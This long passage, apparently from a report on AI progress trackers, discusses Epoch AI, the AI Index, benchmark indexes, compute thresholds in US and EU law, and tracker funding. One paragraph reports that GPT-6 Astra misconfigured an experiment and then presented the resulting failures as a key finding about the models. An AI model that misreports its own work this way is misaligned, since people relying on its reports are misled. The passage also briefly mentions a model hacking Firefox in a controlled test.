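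Shipment data also let researchers compare countries without deciding which models are notable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, compared with five to three in the example of notable models. The two ratios can differ because a country with few chips can still produce many good models if its developers use the chips efficiently or rent computing power abroad.

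The best evidence about companies is financial. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Financial accounts are harder to dispute than a guess about a model's number of parameters, but they combine the cost of training models with the cost of running them for customers.

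Under the same assumptions as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Anthropic's total spending is therefore compatible with Kaplan's statement, but also with a training run ten times as large.

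## Turning many measurements into one figure or chart

Few journalists or legislators will read the whole AI Index or go through Epoch AI's databases model by model, so the people who run trackers also have to decide what a busy reader should remember. They have mostly used three devices: a chart line marking human performance, a short list of findings, and an index that combines many measurements into one number.

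### A line for human performance

A program that scores above the human line has beaten a particular group of people on one benchmark. A job includes many things that a benchmark leaves out, so the score doesn't show that the program can do those people's job.

Epoch AI's staff looked at this difference by testing AI on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to human employees. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and a manager would have rejected or revised all their work.

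In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have been useless until someone noticed the mistake.

The 65% doesn't measure how close AI is to doing the whole job either, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The average also depends on which tasks are included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If all tasks counted equally and that one had scored 100%, including it would have raised the average to about 68%.

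A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of general ability.

Even a model that beat experts at most computer tasks would not match most workers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He pointed out that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

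A careful caption therefore identifies the people tested and the task. For ImageNet it could read: "Error rate of one person sorting photographs into 1,000 categories after practising on 500 images." This is less exciting than "human level", but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about jobs.

### A short list of findings

Lists of findings are the easiest summaries to read and repeat. The AI Index opens with its takeaways, and Epoch AI's newsletter opens with a few bullet points. Readers may mistake a headline for the whole finding, though it is often only the most striking part.

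In the November 11 issue, Bogaart and colleagues described one experiment at three lengths. The experiment involved GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it.

| Length | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Subtitle | An open-weight model hacked Firefox for $1,000. |
| Bullet point | It hacked six versions for about $1,000 each in a controlled test, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users. |
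| Article | The test was offline, and the researchers could not get the same result with the Chrome browser. |

The subtitle is accurate, but someone who read only the subtitle might think the model could break into any up-to-date browser. The bullet point mostly clears up this misunderstanding. Chrome is mentioned only in the article, though it matters for judging how general the danger is. Bogaart and colleagues added that better prompting or a stronger model might also succeed against Chrome.

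Another bullet point was that new AI computing capacity "is doubling every 9 months". Growth had slowed, although this wording sounds like a speed-up. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. "Growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed to a doubling every nine months" would be almost as short and much harder to misunderstand.

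A good headline needs a date and a comparison, and it should include the main limitation if there is room. Hong and colleagues stated the limitation in a heading, "A 65% score is still a failed task", so anyone quoting the number can quote the heading too.

### The AI Vibrancy Index

The first AI Index, in 2017, included what Stanford HAI calls an "exploratory measure" of how lively AI was as a field. This was the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined three trends: the number of AI papers, enrollment in AI courses at Stanford, and venture capital investment in AI startups. Shoham and his colleagues set each to 1 in the year 2000 and took the average:

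index = (papers + enrollment + investment) / 3

If there were five times as many papers as in 2000, for example, papers would count as 5. Scaling the measures this way lets papers, students and dollars be added together, but gives the most weight to whatever has grown fastest.

The 2017 report attributed a dip in enrollment to an "administrative quirk" at Stanford rather than a loss of student interest. The invented round numbers below show how such a dip affects the index.

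| | First year | Second year, normal enrollment | Second year, with the dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Enrollment | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Investment | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Index | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

The index rises by 12% with normal enrollment but falls by 7% with the dip, even though papers and investment have both grown. Someone who saw only the index might think that interest in AI had peaked, when the fall came from a problem with courses at one university. Enrollment has this much influence because it starts at 10, so a 10% change in enrollment moves the index twice as far as a 10% change in papers.

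The choice of base year also affects the index. If investment had been half as large in 2000, it would count as 12 instead of 6 in the first year, and the index would be 9 instead of 7. The year 2000 was the height of the dot-com boom, so investment may well have started from an unusually high level and counted for less afterwards.

A geometric mean (here, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) avoids some of this. A 10% change in any of the three then has the same effect on the index, and the base year does not affect the growth rate. In the example, the dip would still lower the index, though by 3.5% instead of 7%, because no way of averaging can correct a bad measurement.

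The greater danger is that readers will mistake the index for a measure of how good AI is, when none of its three parts measures what AI systems can do. The caption should therefore list the parts, the base year and any known faults in the data, and state that the index measures activity.

### Ranking countries

The 2017 index followed the field as a whole over time, while Stanford's later Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. The tool covers many more measures, and visitors can change how much each one counts, so they can see the weights that a simple average hides.

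That choice can change the ranking. Suppose that country A scores 90 for research and 30 for investment, and country B scores 50 and 60. If w is the share of the weight that goes to investment, their totals are

A = 90 − 60w

B = 50 + 10w

With equal weights, country A leads country B by 60 to 55. If investment counts twice as much as research, B leads by about 57 to 50. B leads whenever investment gets more than 57% of the weight. Both sets of weights are reasonable, and the countries' research and investment scores are the same in each case.

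A country that leads on every measure will rank first whatever the weights. But countries in the middle often have similar scores, so small changes in the weights can move them several places. A newspaper that reports a country has "risen to fifth" should say which weights produced that rank, and ideally whether the country would still be fifth with different weights.

A country's score can also fall without the country doing any worse. Indexes of this kind often give the lowest country 0 on a measure and the highest 100. If the lowest country has no investment, a country with half the leader's investment scores 50. If the leader then doubles its investment and the other country's stays the same, the other country's score drops to 25.

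### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging works even less well for benchmark scores, because different models take different tests. A weak model with 90% on easy tests would rank above a strong one with 40% on very hard tests. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to address this problem. It started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and Epoch AI's *Overview* now gives the number as 41.

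The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted an idea from educational testing. Examiners can compare students who sat different exams if they know how hard the exams were. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

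where e is about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability increases, the score follows an S-shaped curve, which starts near 0%, climbs in the middle and levels off near 100%. The slope determines how steep the climb is.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected score on WeirdML is

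1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

and the same calculation gives 72% for ARC-AGI. The last row of the table applies the formula to 174, the ECI of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models with scores near 145, but it is almost useless at 174. A model five points above Fable 5.2 would score about 3 percentage points higher on WeirdML and less than 0.2 higher on ARC-AGI.

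Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer has to work them out from the scores. Models that have taken more than one test make this possible. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1:

1. Model X scores 88% on the first test and 50% on the second. By the formula, its capability is 20 points above the difficulty of the first test and equal to that of the second. The second test is therefore 20 points harder.
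2. Model Y takes only the first test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
3. Model Z takes only the second test and also scores 50%. It is therefore 20 points more capable than Y, although the two have never taken the same test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model and benchmark pairs had no score. Their program adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the expected scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It didn't use release dates or training compute, but its capability estimates still rose fairly steadily over time.

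The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. This is good for a method that reduces each model to one number, but it leaves a fair amount of variation unexplained.

### What a score of 174 means

Bogaart and colleagues reported Fable 5.2's score of 174 as a record, above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, like that of Arena's ratings, so a score 16% higher than GPT-5's does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% better.

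Only differences between ECI scores can be compared. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability. The comparison helps explain the method, but it could lead readers to mistake an ECI score of 174 for a genius-level IQ. People do not have ECI scores, and the scale has no maximum.

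To make the points more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared models' capabilities with their time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The two measures were closely related, and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Fable 5.2's time horizon would be about 28 times as long as GPT-5's. But the relationship dates from 2025 and may not hold for much stronger models.

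A single number also hides what a model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167. A company choosing between them for programming help by overall score alone would have picked the model that was weaker at programming.

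Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these separate scores keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but use only a model's results in one field. Astra's 170 for math means that it did as well on math tests as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. Ho and colleagues had found similar patterns in earlier models. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench.

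Published scores also change. Epoch AI estimates all the models together, so a new result for one can shift the others. Lee's figure of 166 for Astra had become 169 by November 11. A reader who compared Fable 5.2's 174 with the older figure would calculate a lead of 8 points instead of 5.

In November, Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. The new method also gives the chance that one model is better than another. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, whereas a ranked list would only show Astra above both.

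These probabilities depend on the benchmarks measuring capability accurately. Developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are, and the ranges do not correct for this.

A careful caption for the latest score would be "174 on November 11, 2026, estimated from benchmarks, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150", and it should also give the range. Even with this caption, readers still would not know what the model can do. Epoch AI partly solves this with a chart that converts any ECI back into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

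### Which summaries last

A chart of one benchmark is the easiest kind to explain, but it stops being useful soonest. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why this is hard to avoid. If all the questions are about equally difficult, a benchmark compares models near that level very well but other models poorly. If the difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a larger range but has few questions at each level, so its results are less precise. Adding questions helps, but they cost money to write.

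Headlines go out of date even faster, but the format lasts because the staff write a new list for each edition. The old lists are not much use as a record, since each may cover different subjects. An average like the AI Vibrancy Index can continue as long as its data do, but it is hard to add a new measure because the average would jump for reasons unrelated to AI.

A fitted index is the best choice for a record over many years. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark and estimate its difficulty from the scores of models also tested on older benchmarks. The older benchmarks still help to place older models on the scale. But the index needs a steady supply of new tests. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common scale. If testers stopped writing hard benchmarks, the best new models would soon have too few scores in that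 range to qualify.

The index is also least reliable where readers are most interested. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so there is little data on how hard they are, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty. The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

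The main advantage of a combined measure is that it can show changes in the pace of progress that no single benchmark lasts long enough to show. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as before. But when they tested their method on invented data with no speed-up, it still found one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag a possible acceleration and then looking for other evidence.

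## Checking whether policymakers used the trackers

EFF, the AI Index and Epoch AI all wanted to reach policymakers. Finding out whether policymakers used the data is harder than counting website visitors. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) reports 987,000 active website users and 107 notable mentions in the media and reports, but most of those users probably had no part in making policy. The table lists kinds of use from weakest to strongest.

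| Kind of use | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A visit or download | Epoch AI's website had 987,000 active users in 2025 | Whether any of them worked on policy |
| A press mention | Wired wrote about EFF's project in 2017 | Whether officials read the article |
| A citation in an official document | A US Federal Reserve note cited Epoch AI in October 2025 | Whether the conclusion depended on the figure |
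| A briefing | Epoch AI's staff briefed members of Congress in 2025 | Whether anyone acted on it |
| A rule that depends on the data | A regulator sets a threshold using a tracker's count of models | Whether another source would have led to the same rule |

A citation doesn't show that a figure changed a decision, because the writer may have reached a conclusion first and then looked for a number to support it. Proving influence would require evidence that officials had the data before they decided and would have decided differently without it. Drafts, minutes or interviews with the drafters might provide that evidence. A tracker's staff usually can't, because they know whom they spoke to but not what happened afterwards.

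### Citations and briefings

The best-documented uses of EFF's notebook are by researchers, such as Felten and colleagues, and by other trackers. Officials had little time to use it while it was current, and by 2021 it was more than three years out of date. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) suggests many kinds of data governments could use, and cites the AI Index but not the notebook.

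The AI Index had more direct contact with officials. On October 30, 2019, it held a workshop at Stanford for more than 150 experts, some of them from the public sector. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes over 40 of the talks. One talk described a year-long forecasting tournament that the Index had run with the website Metaculus. The organizers wrote 100 questions they expected to be valuable to policymakers, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions. The summary of this talk gives the forecasters' accuracy but no example of a policymaker who used a forecast.

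Counting citations by name understates how far Epoch AI's figures travel, because the AI Index also prints some of them.

Epoch AI has published a fairly detailed account of its own contacts with governments. The entries below come from its 2025 report, its *2023 Impact Report* and its *Funders* page, which also lists its clients.

| Date | Government or international body | Contact or document |
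|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations, and a discussion of Epoch AI's work in a paper on frontier AI |
| 2023 | Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service | Consultations or joint work |
| 2023 | House of Lords | Evidence to an inquiry on language models |
| April 10, 2025 | International Energy Agency | Citation in *Energy and AI* |
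| 2025 | Members of the US Congress | Briefing at an Aspen Institute conference on AI |
| 2025 | Congressional staff and the UK's AI directorate | Briefings |
| October 6, 2025 | US Federal Reserve | Citation in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* |
| 2026 | EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI | Technical consultations |

Officials in Washington, London and Brussels met Epoch AI's researchers and in some cases paid for their advice, which is good evidence that Epoch AI had access to policymakers. Anyone can check how much the Federal Reserve note and the energy report rely on Epoch AI's figures, but the meetings are much harder to check. Epoch AI prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics, so its closest contacts with officials may leave the least public evidence.

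The dates are also slightly uncertain, because the 2025 report mentions consultations with the EU AI Office but the client page lists them only under 2026. That page may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, so there may have been a smaller contract earlier.

Some of the data reached policymakers through think tanks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published a report on AI trends that relied on Epoch AI's analysis, and the report's author hoped to bring that analysis to more policymakers. ICFG's *Advanced AI*, a paper with recommendations for the EU, named Epoch AI's work on compute trends as one of its two most valuable sources. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch AI that he and his colleagues had relied heavily on its database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI strategy, and that the report then informed conversations with senior German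 policymakers. His account shows more of how the data reached officials than citations can, but Epoch AI chose which testimonials to print.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

The compute threshold is the strongest candidate for a rule that depended on a tracker. Developers have extra legal duties if they use more training compute than the threshold. The United States and the EU each settled on a threshold in late 2023.

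| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| First public appearance | October 30, 2023 | Press report of December 7, 2023 |
| Duties above the threshold | Report to the government | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers |
| Largest models of the time | Below the threshold | Around the threshold |
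| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Duties in force since August 2, 2025 |

Before the thresholds were set, Epoch AI's founders had published their 2022 paper on compute trends, and Epoch AI had maintained the best-known public list of models with compute estimates. It also worked with the Joint Research Centre in 2023, while the Centre was giving scientific support to the people writing the AI Act, so the data could have reached them in time. Epoch AI claimed "a direct impact on government policies" that year, but its report does not name a rule that Epoch AI shaped.

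The US order gives no source or calculation for its number, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary. The idea could also have come from sources other than Epoch AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI developers had supported a threshold of this kind.

The EU figure became public near the end of the negotiations. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen the figure in a compromise text. Negotiators reached a political agreement the next day, December 8, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

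Even experts who later advised the Commission could only infer why the threshold was 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), Alexander Erben and three colleagues wrote that it was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, attributes the same aim to the Commission. It also reports that, according to the Commission, lawmakers had not considered whether the threshold would apply to existing models such as GPT-4. If so, they did not choose it by counting the models on Epoch AI's list.

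The threshold of 10^25 operations is too round a number for its source to be inferred from it. Suppose a drafter wanted the power of ten just below GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Any estimate between 10^25 and 10^26 would have led to the same threshold, so a leak or an informed guess would have been good enough.

Most of the published analysis came after the number was set. The Joint Research Centre began its internal study of the technical details after the December 2023 agreement and concluded that more scientific work was necessary. It then ran a group of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, which produced the study by Erben and colleagues.

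Epoch AI and OpenAI probably helped more generally by making training compute a familiar measure of AI models. But nobody can tell from the public record whether the laws would have been different without them.

### Counting models above the thresholds

Once the thresholds existed, Epoch AI could estimate how many models each one covered. The counts and projections below come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a later Epoch AI list of models, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The projections cover only notable models.

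| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A few | None |
| About mid-2025 | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | 2 |
| Start of 2027, projected in May 2025 | | About 30, or 10 to 80 in other scenarios |
| Start of 2030, projected in May 2025 | | Over 200, or 61 to 528 in other scenarios |

The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the US order the month before, so by Epoch AI's estimates, no publicly released model crossed the US threshold while the order was in force. The order also covered models still in training, so xAI may have had to report Grok-3 before the revocation.

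Of the 33 estimates above 10^25 operations, only nine are labeled "high-precision", while 14 are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative". Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was already known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on that estimate would have wrongly presumed that the model posed a systemic risk.

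Kaplan's statement that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high matters more for the US threshold than for the EU one. Halving the estimates for all five Claude models on the list would move only Claude 3 Opus below the EU threshold of 10^25, leaving 32 models above it. It would also move Claude Opus 4 below the US threshold of 10^26, leaving only Grok-3 above it. The projection of about 30 models by early 2027 may also be too high, since it assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26.

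### Advice to raise the EU threshold

The study by Erben and colleagues is the clearest case of a tracker's data entering an official process. Its co-authors included Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and it used Epoch AI's data to project how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. The projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for an agency to plan its staffing. But Erben and colleagues thought a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and even their lowest projection was above that, so they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

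The study is outside advice, and the Commission published it with a notice that it might not reflect the Commission's position. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, and Sevilla and his co-authors were not writing on behalf of their employers. If the Commission raised the threshold for the reasons in the study, that would be much stronger evidence than any citation that policymakers used the trackers, because the reasoning and data are public.

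A higher threshold would not solve the problem for long. If the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, they catch up with a tenfold increase in

years = log(10) / log(g)

With g = 4.6, this is about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To examine only the largest models, a regulator has to raise it as training runs grow. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, 10^25 would become about 2.1 × 10^26 after two years. But the threshold has to fall as training methods become more efficient if the regulator wants to catch every model with a certain ability. If the compute needed halved each year, 10^25 would become 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. Epoch AI's data can help with either calculation but can't be used to determine which purpose the law should have.

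The US and EU thresholds differ partly because of this kind of choice. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* describes the US order as aimed only at models larger than any that existed at the time, while the EU included the largest models already in use.

Other researchers doubt that either threshold measures the right thing. Hooker (2024) questioned whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined how a developer might obtain a powerful model without crossing the threshold, such as by training it on the outputs of a larger model or giving it more compute when it answers. Training compute may appeal to lawmakers partly because people already measure it, but legislators who rely on a tracker's data may also overlook what the tracker doesn't measure.

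### Proposals that governments measure AI themselves

Of two papers by people close to the AI Index, only one proposed that governments do the measuring. The other was a 2020 workshop report that Mishra and colleagues addressed to researchers. They set out six problems, beginning with how to define AI. Their closest suggestion to a task for governments was that national statistics agencies could update their methods to capture public spending on AI research.

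Whittlestone and Clark made the full proposal a year later. Clark, who had helped found the AI Index, was by then at Anthropic. They wanted governments to test AI systems already on the market, track research progress, and watch who controlled the necessary talent, data and computing power. Governments could pay outside groups for some of the work but should set the goals and keep the main datasets.

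They had several reasons for not leaving this to outside trackers. Universities and think tanks lacked a government's access to national data, and their projects might be short-lived, as EFF's notebook was. If governments did nothing, companies might fund measurements that suited their commercial interests. Governments usually asked groups of experts for advice whenever a problem came up, which was too slow and haphazard. A permanent team inside government would gain expertise and could choose measurements that fitted actual decisions.

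They had a precedent in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Their plan could fail if a government set up a measurement office that had no connection to the people making decisions, so they recommended starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

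Governments have since done part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training compute, which Epoch AI has to estimate from outside. The EU AI Office still consults Epoch AI, which fits the mix of government and outside work that Whittlestone and Clark expected. But in August 2026 *The Closing Window* still urged governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. This goes further than Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to see only what an ordinary customer could. They also expected government monitoring to outlast private projects, but the US reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, while the AI Index has been running since 2017.

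## Paying for a tracker and keeping it independent

Whittlestone and Clark warned that companies might fund measurements that suited their interests. AI companies now help pay for the AI Index and Epoch AI, the two main trackers that still add data. The table compares how the larger trackers have paid for their work.

| Source of money | Example | What it makes easy | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
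| One-off grant | EFF's notebook | Starting quickly, with no customers to please | Updates after the grant runs out |
| University institute with corporate sponsors | AI Index | Attracting well-known advisers and publishing every year | Neutrality towards the sponsors' products |
| Ownership by a technology company | Papers With Code under Meta | Running a free site without raising money | The whole site, if the owner loses interest |
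| Philanthropy plus paid commissions | Epoch AI | Growing fast and giving data away | Independence from one large donor and from clients |

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, which add up to about $47.8 million.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
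| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has provided about 96% of the stated total. General support lets Epoch AI give its databases away without needing someone to pay for each chart. But if Coefficient Giving stopped donating, Epoch AI would have to replace almost all its donations.

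In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) says it spent $5 million that year, 70% more than in 2024, and had 21 full-time staff. If spending stayed at $5 million a year, the October 2026 grant would last four and a half years. If spending kept growing by 70% a year, the grant would pay for 2027 and a few months of 2028.

The donor and the tracker also have personal ties. According to *Announcing Epoch*, the group's founding post, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised the founders in 2022. He was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's estimates when it decides which AI projects to fund, so it has good reason to want accurate data. But it may be more willing to pay for answers to its own questions than to other people's.

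Epoch AI earns money from commissions too, and completed 13 research projects and consultations for clients in 2025. Several clients develop the models that it measures:

- OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, and in 2026 an audit of its data.
- Google DeepMind paid for a test of Gemini Deep Think's math ability and for the *Rosetta Stone* paper, whose method Epoch AI uses in its capabilities index.
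- xAI paid for a test of Grok 4's math ability.
- Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.

The AI Index has also been a client of Epoch AI, as have investors such as Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and spends any profit mainly on its public research. It does not publish its fees. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 from "donors and collaborators", and the donations it lists for that year total about $10 million, so the fees were either small or not fully included in the $10.3 million.

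Google DeepMind also commissioned Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which examined possible obstacles to building ever larger models and found that developers could probably overcome each one. That conclusion suits a company investing heavily in AI, though it may still be right, and anyone can read the argument. Although Epoch AI is free to write what it likes, its clients still choose which questions to pay for.

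### The AI Index's sponsors and advisers

The AI Index had corporate sponsors from the start. Its first backers were AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app, according to Stanford News. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a page on an unofficial wiki, lists the 2026 edition's backers as Google, OpenAI, the IT company Infosys, the data company Quid, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

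If the wiki is right, Quid supports the report and supplies its investment data, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has supported EFF's notebook, the AI Index and Epoch AI. A change in one grant-maker's priorities could therefore affect several trackers at once. The AI Index shows its sponsors' logos but not how much each one gives, so readers can't tell whether Google pays for a twentieth of the work or half of it.

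The 2026 report lists five of the 18 steering committee members with a company: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). All these companies except JPMorgan Chase sell AI models or tools that they develop. The same five people made up more than a third of the committee until January 2026, when Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members, all from universities or research institutes, and two departures.

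These ties matter most where the report compares companies. One of its takeaways ranks a model from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, ahead of the best Chinese model. Stanford HAI lists the contributors to each chapter. Clark is not on any of these lists, but Niebles and Shoham are both on the one for technical performance. The lists show which chapters people with company jobs worked on, but not who chose the takeaways.

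### What OpenAI bought

The FrontierMath dispute of early 2025 is the best-documented case of a sponsor damaging trust in a tracker's work. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems secret because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the math.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after the dispute began, explains the terms under which OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems.

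| Question | Answer under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Who owned the problems? | OpenAI |
| What could OpenAI see? | Every problem, and the solutions to all but 50 |
| Could Epoch AI test any company's models and publish the scores? | Yes |
| Could Epoch AI share the problems with anyone else? | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Could Epoch AI tell the public that OpenAI was involved? | Only with OpenAI's permission |
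| Could Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying? | Yes |

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement. It received permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and said the model had solved 25% of FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

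On January 18, 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained about this on the forum LessWrong. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to email the problems or write them up in common online tools. They were trying to keep the problems from AI companies, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, but OpenAI already had the problems.

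Epoch AI's accounts of what it told contributors differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, replied on LessWrong that some contributors knew an AI company was paying, but not which one. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), director Jaime Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Besiroglu also blamed the contract. The contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI, but it allowed Epoch AI to tell every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

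### The criticism and the test of o3

One complaint was about consent. Some mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI, or would have charged it more than they would charge a nonprofit. This complaint holds even if OpenAI never misused any of the problems.

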